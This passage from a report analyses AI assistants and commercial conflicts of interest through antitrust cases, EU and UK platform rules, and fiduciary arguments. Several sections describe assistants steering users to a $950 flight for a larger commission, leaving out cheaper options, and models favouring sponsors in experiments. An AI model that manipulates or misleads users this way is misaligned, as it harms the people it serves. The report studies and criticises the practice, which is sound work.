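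This disagreement also matters for assistants, because it isn't yet clear who makes the best one. A payment ban would be less risky if several companies offered assistants of similar quality, since users would lose little whichever one Apple chose. But a ban might also be less necessary, because more companies could afford to compete with Google for the placement.

Google and the Justice Department jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date by October 21, when the enforcers filed their *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (US Department of Justice, 2026). The court has not ruled.

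### Europe fined Google for bundling

On July 2, 2026, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a €4.125 billion fine against Google over its Android contracts. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had imposed the original fine in 2018. It objected that phone makers could get Google Play only if they also preinstalled Google Search and Chrome, and that contracts kept them from selling devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved.

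Google argued that people could easily download a rival's app. The Commission replied that most people use what comes with the phone, and cited search data from 2016. People used Google for more than 95% of searches on Android devices, which came with Google Search, but for less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing.

The comparison probably overstates the effect of preinstallation, because people who bought a Windows phone may have liked Microsoft's products more than other people did. Still, the gap between the two kinds of phones is so large that preinstallation probably explains at least part of it. The Bing experiment is better evidence, though it did not include phones.

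In 2022, the EU's General Court heard Google's first appeal and accepted the Commission's reasoning on preinstallation. It agreed that preinstallation gave Google an advantage even though phone makers could add a rival search app and users could download one. A bundle can therefore be illegal in the EU even if it doesn't exclude rivals outright. A company with a dominant app store could face the same objection if it required phone makers to preinstall its assistant.

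Google had shared revenue with some phone makers and carriers on condition that they preinstalled no other search engine on an agreed range of devices. The General Court struck down the Commission's finding that these payments were illegal, because the Commission hadn't properly shown that they could shut out a competitor as efficient as Google. The court then reduced the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion.

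Payments for defaults have survived in both the EU and the US, but for different reasons. In the EU, the Commission failed to prove that the payments it challenged were harmful. In the US, Mehta found that Google's contracts did harm competition, but he thought a ban on payments would hurt too many others.

The European case also took eight years from the Commission's decision to the final judgment. Assistants changed so much in that time that a court order about today's assistants could be out of date before it is final. Partly for this reason, the EU now also relies on the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for large platforms in advance.

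### ChatGPT on the iPhone

Apple built OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system so that Siri can send it questions that Siri can't answer well. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes a competing chatbot, Grok. In August 2025, xAI and Musk's social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in Fort Worth, Texas, seeking billions of dollars. They accused the two companies of conspiring to monopolize the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone.

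Their theory resembled the one in the case against Google. They argued that questions from iPhone users help OpenAI improve ChatGPT, and that rivals without access to those questions fall behind. They also accused Apple of favoring ChatGPT in its App Store rankings. The judge let the case proceed, deciding only that the claims could be valid if the alleged facts were true.

Constantin (2026) reports in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* that Apple and OpenAI said the arrangement was never exclusive. That would be an important difference from Apple's contract with Google, but it might not have settled the case. Mehta found that Google's contracts with Android phone makers were exclusive in practice, although they allowed rival search engines. In the ChatGPT case, a court could similarly ask whether Apple had a real opportunity to add Grok or another chatbot and, if so,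 why it didn't.

Even an exclusive place in Siri would probably give OpenAI less of an advantage than Google gets from being Safari's default. Safari sends searches to Google automatically, whereas Siri answers many questions itself and passes only some to ChatGPT. iPhone users can also download Grok and ask it directly, though they can't reach it through Siri as they can ChatGPT.

On September 14, 2026, Musk's companies asked the court to dismiss their claims against Apple, without giving a reason, and said they would continue to pursue OpenAI (Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). The next day, OpenAI asked to see the settlement terms, which it said might undermine the remaining claims (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge refused because the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against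 OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

Outsiders therefore don't know whether Apple paid money, promised Grok a place on the iPhone or gave up nothing. The claims against OpenAI could still lead to a ruling on the ChatGPT deal, but Apple, which decides what Siri can connect to, is no longer a defendant.

### Gemini on Samsung phones and inside Siri

In January 2025, Google began paying Samsung to preinstall its Gemini assistant, according to testimony given that April. Samsung received a fixed monthly amount for each device and a share of the app's advertising revenue, under a contract of at least two years.

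Google later pointed to this agreement when it asked for looser rules on AI products. Mehta replied that he had described the agreement only to show that his 2024 ruling was already changing how Google wrote its contracts. The judgment bars Google from keeping or signing a contract of that length. The companies can replace the agreement with annual contracts, and Google can pay as much as before.

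Samsung's share of advertising revenue also gives it a conflict of interest. Samsung decides which assistant its users get, and it earns more if Gemini brings in more ad revenue by showing them sponsored options. A fixed payment wouldn't give Samsung a stake in what Gemini recommends.

In the Gemini deal, Apple pays Google rather than the reverse. The two companies announced a multiyear agreement in January 2026 for Apple to base its next AI models on Gemini, including those behind a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year.

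The one-year limit may not apply to this deal, because it covers contracts to distribute Google's AI products, and a court could decide that a Google model inside Apple's assistant isn't such a product. Apple remains the operator, so it writes Siri's instructions and decides which sources Siri uses. But the mock-shop experiments showed that a model's own tendencies also affect what it recommends. If Siri and Samsung's preinstalled assistant both rely on Gemini models, people who switch between an iPhone and a Samsung phone may hear about many of the same products.

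## How do rules on self-preferencing and access apply to assistants?

The EU bans large platforms from ranking their own services above similar ones, and a single spoken recommendation can count as a ranking. But the ban covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and by April 2026 it had not designated any virtual assistant. Other EU rules will give rival assistants access to Android features that Google has kept for Gemini, but these rules don't govern what those assistants recommend.

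### What the Google Shopping case made illegal

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion over Google Shopping, its service for comparing prices across online shops. Google showed its own comparison results in a box with pictures at or near the top of the search page. Rival comparison services appeared as plain links, and Google's algorithms could demote them. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on the fourth page of results.

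The Commission used click data to show why placement mattered. The ten results on the first page got about 95% of clicks on ordinary results, and the top one got about 35%. The first result on the second page got about 1%. Moving the same result from first place to third cut its clicks by about half, so relevance alone does not explain why people click the top result.

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision against Google in September 2024. Google broke the law because it dominated search, rival comparison services couldn't easily replace the traffic it sent them, and it demoted those services but not its own. The court did not hold that a dominant company must always treat rivals' products like its own.

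To bring a similar case against an assistant's operator, the Commission would have to show that the operator dominates a market and that its favoritism could harm competition. The Google Shopping investigation took more than six years, and the appeals took another seven.

### Nine services that Google favored

The Digital Markets Act removes most of that burden because Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing whether or not anyone can prove harm. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission found that Google Search was breaking this rule and fined Google €460 million (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million total was for restrictions on app developers in Google's app store.

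PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the full 153-page decision. The nine services are Google's tools for comparing products, flights, trains, hotels and local places, along with Google Maps, translation, sports results and games, such as the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire".

The Commission applied a three-part test for self-preferencing. The test is met if Google offers a service distinct from its search engine and shows it with the search results, other companies offer similar services that also appear there, and Google treats its own service more favorably.

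A box on the results page counts as a distinct service if people can use it to filter and compare offers before buying, or to do something unrelated to searching the web, such as playing a game. It also counts if Google fills it from a limited pool of sources, as it does with sports results, which come mostly from licensed data.

The Commission interpreted "ranking" as any form of relative prominence, including how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. A hotel site could therefore be the first ordinary link on the page and still rank below Google's hotel box, which has a map, prices and a calendar. Google also can't, without a good reason, require rivals to become its business partners to get equal prominence, because that would turn them into suppliers to its own service.

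The Commission treated lower prominence as a disadvantage in itself, and didn't have to show that Google's rivals lost clicks or that users got worse results. This makes the rule much easier to enforce, but it also makes a violation little evidence of harm to users. The research on Amazon showed that a platform can rank its own products higher with almost no short-run harm to shoppers.

### Google's reply and the order to comply

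Google argued that the Commission had defined a search engine too narrowly. The DMA's definition of search results includes direct answers as well as links, so Google considered its boxes part of the search engine rather than separate services. Google also wanted evidence of how users see the boxes. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but it judged each box by its function rather than by how users see it.

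Google also says that the rules hurt businesses that sell directly to customers. In 2024, it said that its changes to comply with the DMA had cut free clicks to the booking pages of businesses such as hotels and airlines by as much as 30%. Some of those travelers may still book the same room through a comparison site, but the hotel usually pays that site a commission, so it can still lose money.

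Google told the Commission in Alphabet's *DMA Public Consultation* (2025) that it had submitted over 40 possible solutions on Article 6(5) alone, and that complying with the DMA had made some of its services worse. Rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision, but on the day of the fine they wrote in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that it was still unresolved how compliance would work in practice.

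The Commission gave Google 60 days from notification to comply. Google can either give similar services the same prominence as its own or stop giving its own services extra prominence. Before the decision, Google had already begun testing changes for shopping, hotels and flights, which the Commission called substantial progress.

The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, although the DMA allows up to 10%. The Commission kept it low partly because this was one of its first decisions under the DMA. If Google doesn't comply, the Commission can impose further penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, or about €49 million, for each day of delay. At that rate, the penalties would exceed the original fine after ten days. Rivals can also sue for damages, as the payments company Klarna did successfully in Stockholm over Google Shopping.

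### Could the ruling apply to AI answers?

The decision doesn't cover AI Mode or AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of many Google searches. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and the European Commission said in July that it would continue to discuss them.

Some of the reasoning applies easily to assistants. If AI Mode shows hotels from a feed that only Google's partners can join, and users can compare and book them there, the Commission could call this a distinct service, as it did with the hotel box. A written answer drawn from the open web is a harder case, because it may be a search result in another format. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court has interpreted "separate product" narrowly in a case about an AI Overview, and acknowledged that it is unsettled whether such summaries are part of a search engine.

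### Is one spoken recommendation a "ranking"?

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) defines ranking as the relative prominence of goods or services offered through a virtual assistant, among other services, "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". The definition also applies regardless of the technology used, so an operator can't avoid the rule by having its assistant speak.

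Equal treatment is harder to define when an assistant recommends only one service. On a web page, Google can show its own hotel service and a rival's in boxes of the same size. An assistant that names one booking service can't give another the same prominence in the same answer. It could ask users which service they prefer, or choose by criteria that don't depend on who owns the service.

The ban also doesn't cover steering users toward other companies' products, such as a hotel that pays the operator a higher commission than a better hotel does. Article 6(5) requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" for ranking, which might cover such cases. But the July decision was about Google's own services, so it doesn't settle whether it does.

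A rival booking service has a much stronger case if the assistant sends the user to the operator's own booking service. But the user may be no better off if the rival wins, because the rival could recommend the same hotel for the same commission.

### Which assistants do the EU rules cover?

The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but the European Commission must designate each service before the obligations apply. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, lists 23 designated services from seven companies. They include search engines, browsers, operating systems and marketplaces, but no virtual assistants. The Commission wrote that it would assess whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants.

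| Service | Does the EU ban on self-preferencing apply? |
|---|---|
| Google Search | Yes, but Google and the Commission are still discussing AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Amazon's shopping assistant | Probably, when it recommends products inside Amazon's designated marketplace |
| Gemini, Siri and Alexa as separate assistants | Not as of April 2026 |
| ChatGPT | Not as of September 2026 |

The missing designations also affect choice screens. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to let people choose among the main virtual assistants when they first use the gatekeeper's own assistant, but only if the Commission has designated that assistant. An Android user in the EU can therefore see a choice screen for browsers but not for assistants.

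Some chatbots may not qualify as virtual assistants under the DMA, which defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, based on them, provides access to other services or controls connected devices. According to the law firm Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence*, lawmakers had Siri and Alexa in mind, but the definition could include ChatGPT and Claude. An agent that orders a taxi through another company's app fits the definition well, but a chatbot that only writes text may not. The think tank ICLE notes that the Commission can't designate a standalone AI service, however large, unless it fits one of the law's categories.

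ChatGPT could also qualify as a search engine. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that from January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks of its service, pay for independent audits, publish a database of its ads and give researchers access to data. These duties could make steering easier to detect, but they don't stop OpenAI from favoring its own services.

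Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation under the DMA is now plausible, though the test would be harder to meet. The DMA presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if one of its services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years in a row. ChatGPT's search feature has 159.1 million EU users, but OpenAI reported only about 11 million in late 2024, so ChatGPT probably can't meet the three-year test before 2028. The Commission could designate OpenAI sooner, after an investigation, if it expects ChatGPT's position to become entrenched.

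### Eleven Android features for rival assistants

On July 16, a week before the search decision, the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android that Google's own AI services have. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires the owner of a designated operating system to provide this kind of interoperability free of charge. About 60% of EU smartphone users have an Android phone, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission set out what Google must do but didn't accuse it of breaking the law, so there was no fine.

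The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists the eleven features, which fall into four groups.

| What the assistant needs to do | Features that Google must open |
|---|---|
| Start when the user wants it | Holding down the home button; a wake word |
| Understand the situation | Data that apps store on the phone; live input from the microphone, camera and screen; suggestions based on what the user is doing |
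| Carry out tasks | Actions that apps offer to assistants; control of apps in a background window; phone settings |
| Run quickly and reliably | Google's AI models on the phone; the rival's own models on the phone; running in the background |

A user could then wake a rival assistant by voice and ask it to order the items on a shopping list from a supermarket. The assistant would open the list, find each item in the supermarket's app and place the order while the user did something else. Users must consent before an assistant gets this kind of access.

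Google has until August 1, 2027, to open the features, and the Commission expects users to start benefiting in July 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. It can't reserve access for the phone's default assistant, and the order also covers Android phones from other manufacturers. But those manufacturers may still sell the default position, so a rival could have a working wake word on a phone that comes with Gemini as the default.

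The order applies only to Android. Apple's iPhone software is also a designated operating system, so Apple has the same general duty under Article 6(7). However, the Commission would need separate proceedings to specify what that duty means for Siri's rivals.

A second order that day requires Google to share anonymized search data with competitors from January 2027. Chatbots with a search function are eligible, so the data could help an assistant find options it would otherwise miss.

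### Google's security objection

Google announced on September 29 that it was challenging both orders. Oliver Bethell, its senior director for competition, said the orders would "weaken vital security protections on Android" and expose people's private searches, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Sood's *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (2026) reports that the case is before the EU's General Court. An order stays in effect during a challenge unless the court suspends it.

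The security concern is reasonable, because a malicious or hijacked assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could, for example, read private messages or buy things with a stored card. The DMA allows a gatekeeper to protect its system with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

The Commission therefore allows Google to restrict five of the features to assistants with a security certificate. These features include controlling other apps and reading the data they store. Google must accept applications from May 1, 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

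Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this leaves Google with too much power over its competitors. The five features are among the most valuable to a rival assistant. Independent certifiers will share the work, but Google approves them, writes the detailed criteria and can suspend an assistant on evidence of serious harm. Some criteria are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier order about the iPhone, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper can't use its own discretion to decide who gets access.

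The article suggests that the Commission changed its approach because AI agents are riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That seems a good reason to require certification, but a weaker reason to give Google so much control over it. A certifier that Google could neither appoint nor dismiss would address the security concern with less risk to competition.

### Britain regulates Google Search but not Gemini

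British law lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) write specific rules for each large company it designates. In October 2025, it designated Google in search, where the company handles more than 90% of UK queries. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review.

In January 2026, the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly, including in its AI answers, and to give businesses an effective way to complain. It also proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. The CMA can regulate AI Mode under its designation of Google, but not the Gemini app, even though a British user could ask either one for a hotel.

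The same gap could affect the choice screens that the CMA proposed in September. Someone might pick an assistant from the official list and assume that the regulator oversees its advice, although they can't tell from the list how the assistant chooses what to recommend.

### The US case against Amazon

The United States has no general ban on self-preferencing. A bill that would have banned it on the largest platforms passed a Senate committee in 2022 but never became law. The closest federal case is the one the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states brought against Amazon in September 2023.

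The FTC accuses Amazon of making its search results worse by filling them with paid ads, including some it knew were irrelevant, and by favoring its own products over others it knew were better. Amazon denies breaking the law and says its practices have increased competition and benefited shoppers.

The FTC's main claims concern how Amazon keeps its power, not how it ranks products. The FTC alleges that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, and effectively requires sellers to use its warehouses and delivery service for their products to qualify for Prime. It uses the poor search results mainly as evidence of monopoly power, because a store with strong competitors would lose customers if it buried the products they wanted. In the earlier model's terms, the FTC is arguing that Amazon's λ is low because shoppers have nowhere else to go.

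Judge John Chun let the FTC's main claims against Amazon proceed in September 2024 and later scheduled a trial for February 2027. Even if the FTC wins, the ruling may not make biased recommendations illegal in themselves. But Chun could restrict Amazon's ranking practices as a remedy, and the FTC could ask him to include the shopping assistant. Judge Mehta similarly extended his remedies from search to AI products in the case against Google.

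### A rival assistant can steer too

Access rules let users choose another assistant, but they don't require that assistant to give honest advice. A company whose assistant gets its own wake word on Android can still recommend a $950 flight over others because it pays a higher commission. The ban on self-preferencing won't apply to that company unless it is also a gatekeeper. Google's certification won't prevent such recommendations either, because it covers security, privacy and integrity, and the Commission has barred Google from adding commercial requirements.

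Access to the user's screen and messages could even make steering more effective. An assistant can learn that the user is in a hurry or has just been paid, and use this to find a flight that suits them or to judge how expensive a flight they will accept.

Easier switching makes steering riskier for the operator only if users notice it, and few people in the book experiment noticed concealed persuasion.

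The part of the Android order with the latest deadline may help users find options their assistant leaves out. Once several assistants can listen for their own wake words, a user can ask a second one about the same flight without opening an app, and its answer may include the $500 ticket that the first didn't mention.

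## What does loyalty to the user require when the operator profits from the choice?

A default assistant that people rely on for months should probably not let commissions influence its advice at all, while an airline's assistant can reasonably promote that airline's flights. For cases in between, people disagree about whether disclosing a conflict of interest to users is enough, and whether ads can appear beside an answer without affecting it. OpenAI has promised not to bias ChatGPT through its system prompts, but other companies can build biased assistants on OpenAI's models.

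The two flights from the earlier example show where the positions differ. Flight A costs $500 and pays the operator $5, while flight B, which is no better, costs $950 and pays $95.

### Loyalty: income must not shape the advice

The strictest position comes from fiduciary law, which governs trustees and others who make decisions on someone else's behalf. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company that controls an AI assistant can owe its users a fiduciary duty. The company makes choices that affect users' interests, users can't check those choices, and they rely on the assistant more as they share more with it. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user, because power over someone isn't enough to create the duty; employers have that too. Lange thinks that a company undertakes this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and invites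 reliance, and that small print can't cancel the undertaking.

Someone who uses an assistant once to book a ticket might not be owed this duty. But Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the conditions if a person has used it for months, set custom instructions and trusted it with personal information. Many default assistants fit that description. If one company trains the model and another runs the service, each has duties for the part it controls.

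A fiduciary can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. In Lange's example, a trustee invests a client's money in a venture she profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she based the decision partly on her own interest. By the same reasoning, an operator that picks a flight for the commission is disloyal even when that flight is the best one.

Lange describes three ways to deal with a conflict. The company must eliminate it if possible. If that isn't possible, the company must neutralize it, so that it doesn't affect the advice, and if that fails too, the company must stop the activity. An operator that always recommends flight A therefore hasn't necessarily done enough. It could replace the two commissions with a flat fee, so by keeping the $95 deal it keeps a conflict it could remove. (A flat fee still rewards the operator for selling some flight rather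 than none, but it removes the reason to prefer B.)

Lange suggests neutralizing a conflict of interest by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design what affects users, and by having outsiders review how the company trains and tests its models. The company would also record the reasons for its decisions and make specific people accountable for them. Lange doubts that current methods can neutralize the conflict for an assistant trained to keep people engaged, because the commercial goal is then part of what the model learns.

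Commissions should be easier to isolate than engagement, because an operator can keep commission rates out of both the system prompt and the training data. But if the operator trains the model on which answers brought in the most money, the same problem arises.

The duty also limits what an operator can change later. OpenAI takes no commission on Wallet purchases for now. Under Lange's account, if it began to charge one, it would have to tell users in advance and explain why. Even an announced change would breach the duty if it served only the company's commercial interests and defeated users' reasonable expectations.

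The main objections to this position predate today's assistants. Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that the law treat digital service providers as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that such companies have conflicts of interest built into their business, that courts couldn't enforce the duty at such a scale, and that the fiduciary label could crowd out stronger measures. In response, Lange limits the duty to assistants that people use over time and offers it as a complement to regulation and competition policy.

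That answer addresses the worry about crowding out better than it addresses the other two. Assistants have so many users that a duty owed only to them still covers an enormous number of people. If an operator can't eliminate or neutralize its conflict of interest, Lange's remedy is to stop, which could leave people who can't pay without an assistant, unless flat fees from sellers covered the cost.

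### Disclosure: steering is acceptable if the user knows

On a more permissive view, adults can agree to biased advice if they know about the bias. Someone might prefer a free assistant that earns commissions to one that costs $20 a month. One theory of fiduciary law supports this view. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, whom Lange cites, argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are just the contract terms people would have agreed to if they had bargained. If so, a user and an operator could presumably agree on different terms. Lange leaves that dispute open.

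US advertising rules provide a minimum standard. Wu and colleagues cite the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2020 position that a company deceives consumers if it presents a seemingly objective ranking without disclosing that payments determine the order. An assistant comes close to doing this if it recommends flight B as the best choice without mentioning the $95.

The main difficulty is deciding what the user has to know. Suppose the assistant adds, "We may earn a commission on this booking." That is true of both flights, and the user still doesn't know about A. To judge the advice, the user would need something more like "We earn $95 on this flight, and there is a $500 one that pays us $5." Hardly anyone would then buy B, so the steering would fail. In a case this lopsided, a disclosure informative enough to justify the steering would also leave the operator little to gain from it.

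Disclosure makes more sense when the options differ in ways that people value differently. If B were a nonstop flight on a better airline, some users would choose it even after hearing about A and both commissions, and it is hard to see how the operator would have wronged them.

The timing of the disclosure matters too. Wu and colleagues conclude from FTC guidance that an assistant can't get a user to commit and only then ask them to check the details, so mentioning the commission on the payment screen would be too late. A warning at sign-up is too early. Lange writes that users forget such warnings about flattery or assume the current conversation is an exception, and the same is probably true of commissions. The remaining option is to disclose the commission alongside the recommendation, but in the book experiment even clear labels did little to change what people chose.

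### Separation: ads beside the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to people on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, describes them as sponsored links with small graphics at the bottom of the chat. OpenAI pledged that ads wouldn't affect the answers and that advertisers wouldn't see users' conversations, only totals such as views and clicks.

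In the flight example, the assistant would recommend A and an ad for B could appear underneath. The best argument for this arrangement is that ads pay for a service people get free, and a user can ignore them without losing any of the advice. The operator's rule is also simple to state, because nobody has to decide how much commercial influence on an answer is too much.

Battelle doubts that the separation will last. He compares the launch to the early, modest ads on Google and Facebook, and notes that OpenAI reserved the right to "support additional formats, objectives and buying models". His prediction is based on other companies and isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its pledge. But he identifies a weakness in the pledge, which is voluntary and which OpenAI can revise.

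Even strictly separating ads from answers leaves the operator with a commercial interest in the conversation. OpenAI chooses ads using the conversation's topic, past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. A conversation that reveals a plan to fly on Friday is presumably worth more than one that doesn't. An operator could therefore earn more if its assistant asked one more question about travel plans, even if every answer were impartial.

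The operator also decides who can advertise. Sostav.ru's *ChatGPT запретили рекламировать конкурентов* (2026), a Russian trade report whose title means "ChatGPT barred from advertising competitors", says OpenAI notified AI services of the ban in September. Such a ban means the operator's own interests can affect which options users see on the page, even if neither the ban nor the ads change the assistant's answers.

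Separating ads from advice also depends on having a screen. A spoken answer has no space beneath it, so an ad has to come before, during or after the advice, in the same voice. An agent that completes a purchase on its own simply buys one product or another and has no place to show an ad, so separation means banning payments from influencing what it buys.

### Ordinary commerce: a shop's assistant may sell for the shop

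People don't expect an airline's ticket clerk to mention a rival's cheaper flight. Tannenbaum applies the same idea to AI by distinguishing an adviser that works for the buyer from a sales agent that works for the merchant. Both can be legitimate, but only the sales agent should answer objections and encourage a purchase, because the adviser is supposed to leave the user free to buy nothing.

Tannenbaum still sets limits on the seller. A good sales response respects the buyer's firm requirements, recommends a product only if one fits, and proposes only actions the agent can carry out. An airline that sells only flight B could promote it to someone with a flexible budget. If the customer had said they couldn't spend more than $600, the assistant would have to say it had nothing suitable. The company is also responsible for what its assistant promises. Wu and colleagues mention Air Canada,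 which eventually had to honor a nonexistent refund policy that its chatbot had described.

The argument depends on users knowing that they are talking to a seller. Operators have a reason to keep this vague, because a seller that makes its role plain may sell less. Research that Tannenbaum cites found that buyers examine a recommendation more critically when its commercial motive is obvious, and that explicit signs of a profit motive can lower what people will pay for products an AI recommends.

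A default assistant doesn't fit the role of a seller well. Someone who asks their phone for a flight hasn't chosen to deal with a seller, and the same assistant may have summarized their email an hour earlier. A booking site is harder to classify, because it sells tickets but also appears to compare them for the customer. Once an agent has the user's card and permission to choose, it is acting as the buyer. A seller may recommend the $950 flight, but it can't fairly accept its own offer on the customer's behalf.

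### What each position permits

| Position | What the assistant may say | What it may omit | What it may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | That A is the better choice | Flights this user has no reason to want | A, or B if the user prefers it |
| Disclosure | That B is a good choice and pays the operator more | Possibly A, unless the disclosure must include better alternatives | B, if the user agrees after the disclosure |
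| Separation | That A is the better choice, with an ad for B nearby | The same flights it would omit if there were no ads | A, or B if the user chooses it from the ad |
| Ordinary commerce | True things in favor of B | Flights the shop doesn't sell, and perhaps cheaper ones it does | B, if the user approves that purchase |

These positions can apply to different products. Ordinary commerce suits an assistant on an airline's own website. Separation suits a general chatbot with a screen, if the operator keeps its promise. Loyalty is the most convincing standard for a default assistant that gives one spoken answer or spends the user's money, because its users have the least opportunity to protect themselves. Disclosure works best in addition to the other standards.

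### Would the recommendation change if the commissions were swapped?

One proposed test of loyalty is to swap what the two sellers pay, keep everything else the same and see whether the advice changes. If R is the assistant's whole response, x is the user's request and the available flights, and c_A and c_B are the payments, the operator passes if

R(x, c_A, c_B) = R(x, c_B, c_A).

In the flight example, an operator that ignores future business recommends B, which earns it $57 on average. After the swap, A pays $95 and B pays $5. Recommending A would then earn $85.50 on average and recommending B only $3, so the operator switches to A. Neither the flights nor the user's needs have changed, so the payments must have determined the advice.

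It matters whether the test swaps dollars or percentages. The table shows the test applied to the same two flights and an operator that cares only about today's income.

| What sellers pay | Before the swap | After the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 on A, $95 on B | B | A | Fails |
| 6% on both, swapping percentages | B | B | Passes |
| 6% on both, swapping dollar amounts | B | A | Fails |
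| $20 on either | A | A | Passes |

If both flights carry the same percentage commission, swapping the percentages changes nothing, even though the operator earns more from the expensive flight and recommends it. Swapping the dollar amounts ($30 and $57) exposes this bias.

Passing the test shows only that the payments used in it didn't change the advice. Suppose the operator values each dollar of user surplus at 20 cents in future business. It would recommend A before and after the original swap, but would switch to B if B's airline raised its commission above $147.50. A loyal operator would recommend the same flight at any commission, so an auditor should also try much larger payments.

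The test can also miss a model that favors sponsors regardless of how much they pay, as many did in the flight experiment. Such a model could pass if an auditor swapped the amounts but kept the same airline as the sponsor, so the auditor has to swap the sponsorship too. Wu and colleagues did part of this by choosing the sponsors at random, but the sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so they didn't test what the models would do if the cheap flight were sponsored.

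The test's most serious gap is that it can miss bias introduced before the model sees any flights. Suppose the operator searches only airlines that pay at least a 5% commission. Flight A pays 1%, so the model never sees it and instead compares B with a $980 flight that pays $50. The model picks B, and picks it again after the auditor swaps those two commissions. The operator passes the test, and the user pays $450 more than necessary. To catch this, the auditor would have to change the commissions before the system decides which airlines to search. Even that could fail if the operator chose its list of airlines months ago, or if the model learned to prefer expensive flights from old sales data.

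The swap also detects some influence that doesn't harm the user. If two flights are identical and cost the same, an operator might favor the one that pays it more. Its recommendation would change with the swap, so it would fail the test. Lange's account treats this as a breach, but it isn't steering, because no other option would have served the user better. The test therefore tracks the duty of loyalty more closely than it tracks harm, and an operator could also pass it while giving everyone equally bad advice.

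### How many options does the assistant have to mention?

An assistant can be loyal to the user without giving a long list of options. Wu and colleagues apply the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that a speaker should say neither more nor less than the listener needs. They conclude that an assistant shouldn't leave out necessary details, such as the price or the sponsorship, or promote products so much that it frustrates the user.

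A simple way to apply this is to mention another option if

p × g > c,

where p is the chance that the user would prefer it, g is how much better off they would then be, and c is the cost of hearing about it. Take the assistant that offers a nonstop at 9:40 for $212 and doesn't mention a $150 flight two hours later. Suppose 30% of users would prefer the later flight and would gain $40 on average from the switch. Mentioning it is worth $12, far more than a few seconds of attention. If a third flight has a 2% chance of being preferred and a $5 gain, mentioning it is worth 10 cents, and most people would rather not hear about it. The right number of options therefore depends on how much they differ and how well the assistant knows the user. If one flight is clearly best for this user, one is enough.

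A user who says "just pick one" has asked not to hear the alternatives, so leaving out thirteen flights doesn't wrong them in itself. But they presumably want the assistant to choose for them rather than for the operator. Dropping the $150 flight to keep the answer short is a mistake, while dropping it because the airline pays the operator less is disloyal. The commission swap is useful because nobody can tell the two apart from a single answer.

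An assistant can also wrong the user when its operator earns the same from every option. Lange's duty of candor requires a company to disclose facts that users need to protect their interests. Someone who asks for one flight and hears only about the $950 ticket would surely want to know about the $500 one, so an assistant that knows this and stays silent has failed the user.

OpenAI addresses a related problem in its newest guidance for its models, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI instructs the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but not to treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. This supports mentioning the cheaper flight and letting the user choose.

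Under the guidance, the model should also check with users when it finds a new opportunity they might want. An operator could use this to justify interrupting users with an offer of flight B after they have already chosen flight A. By the swap test, the interruption serves the operator if the assistant would interrupt to offer B only when B pays the operator more.

### What companies promise about their own assistants

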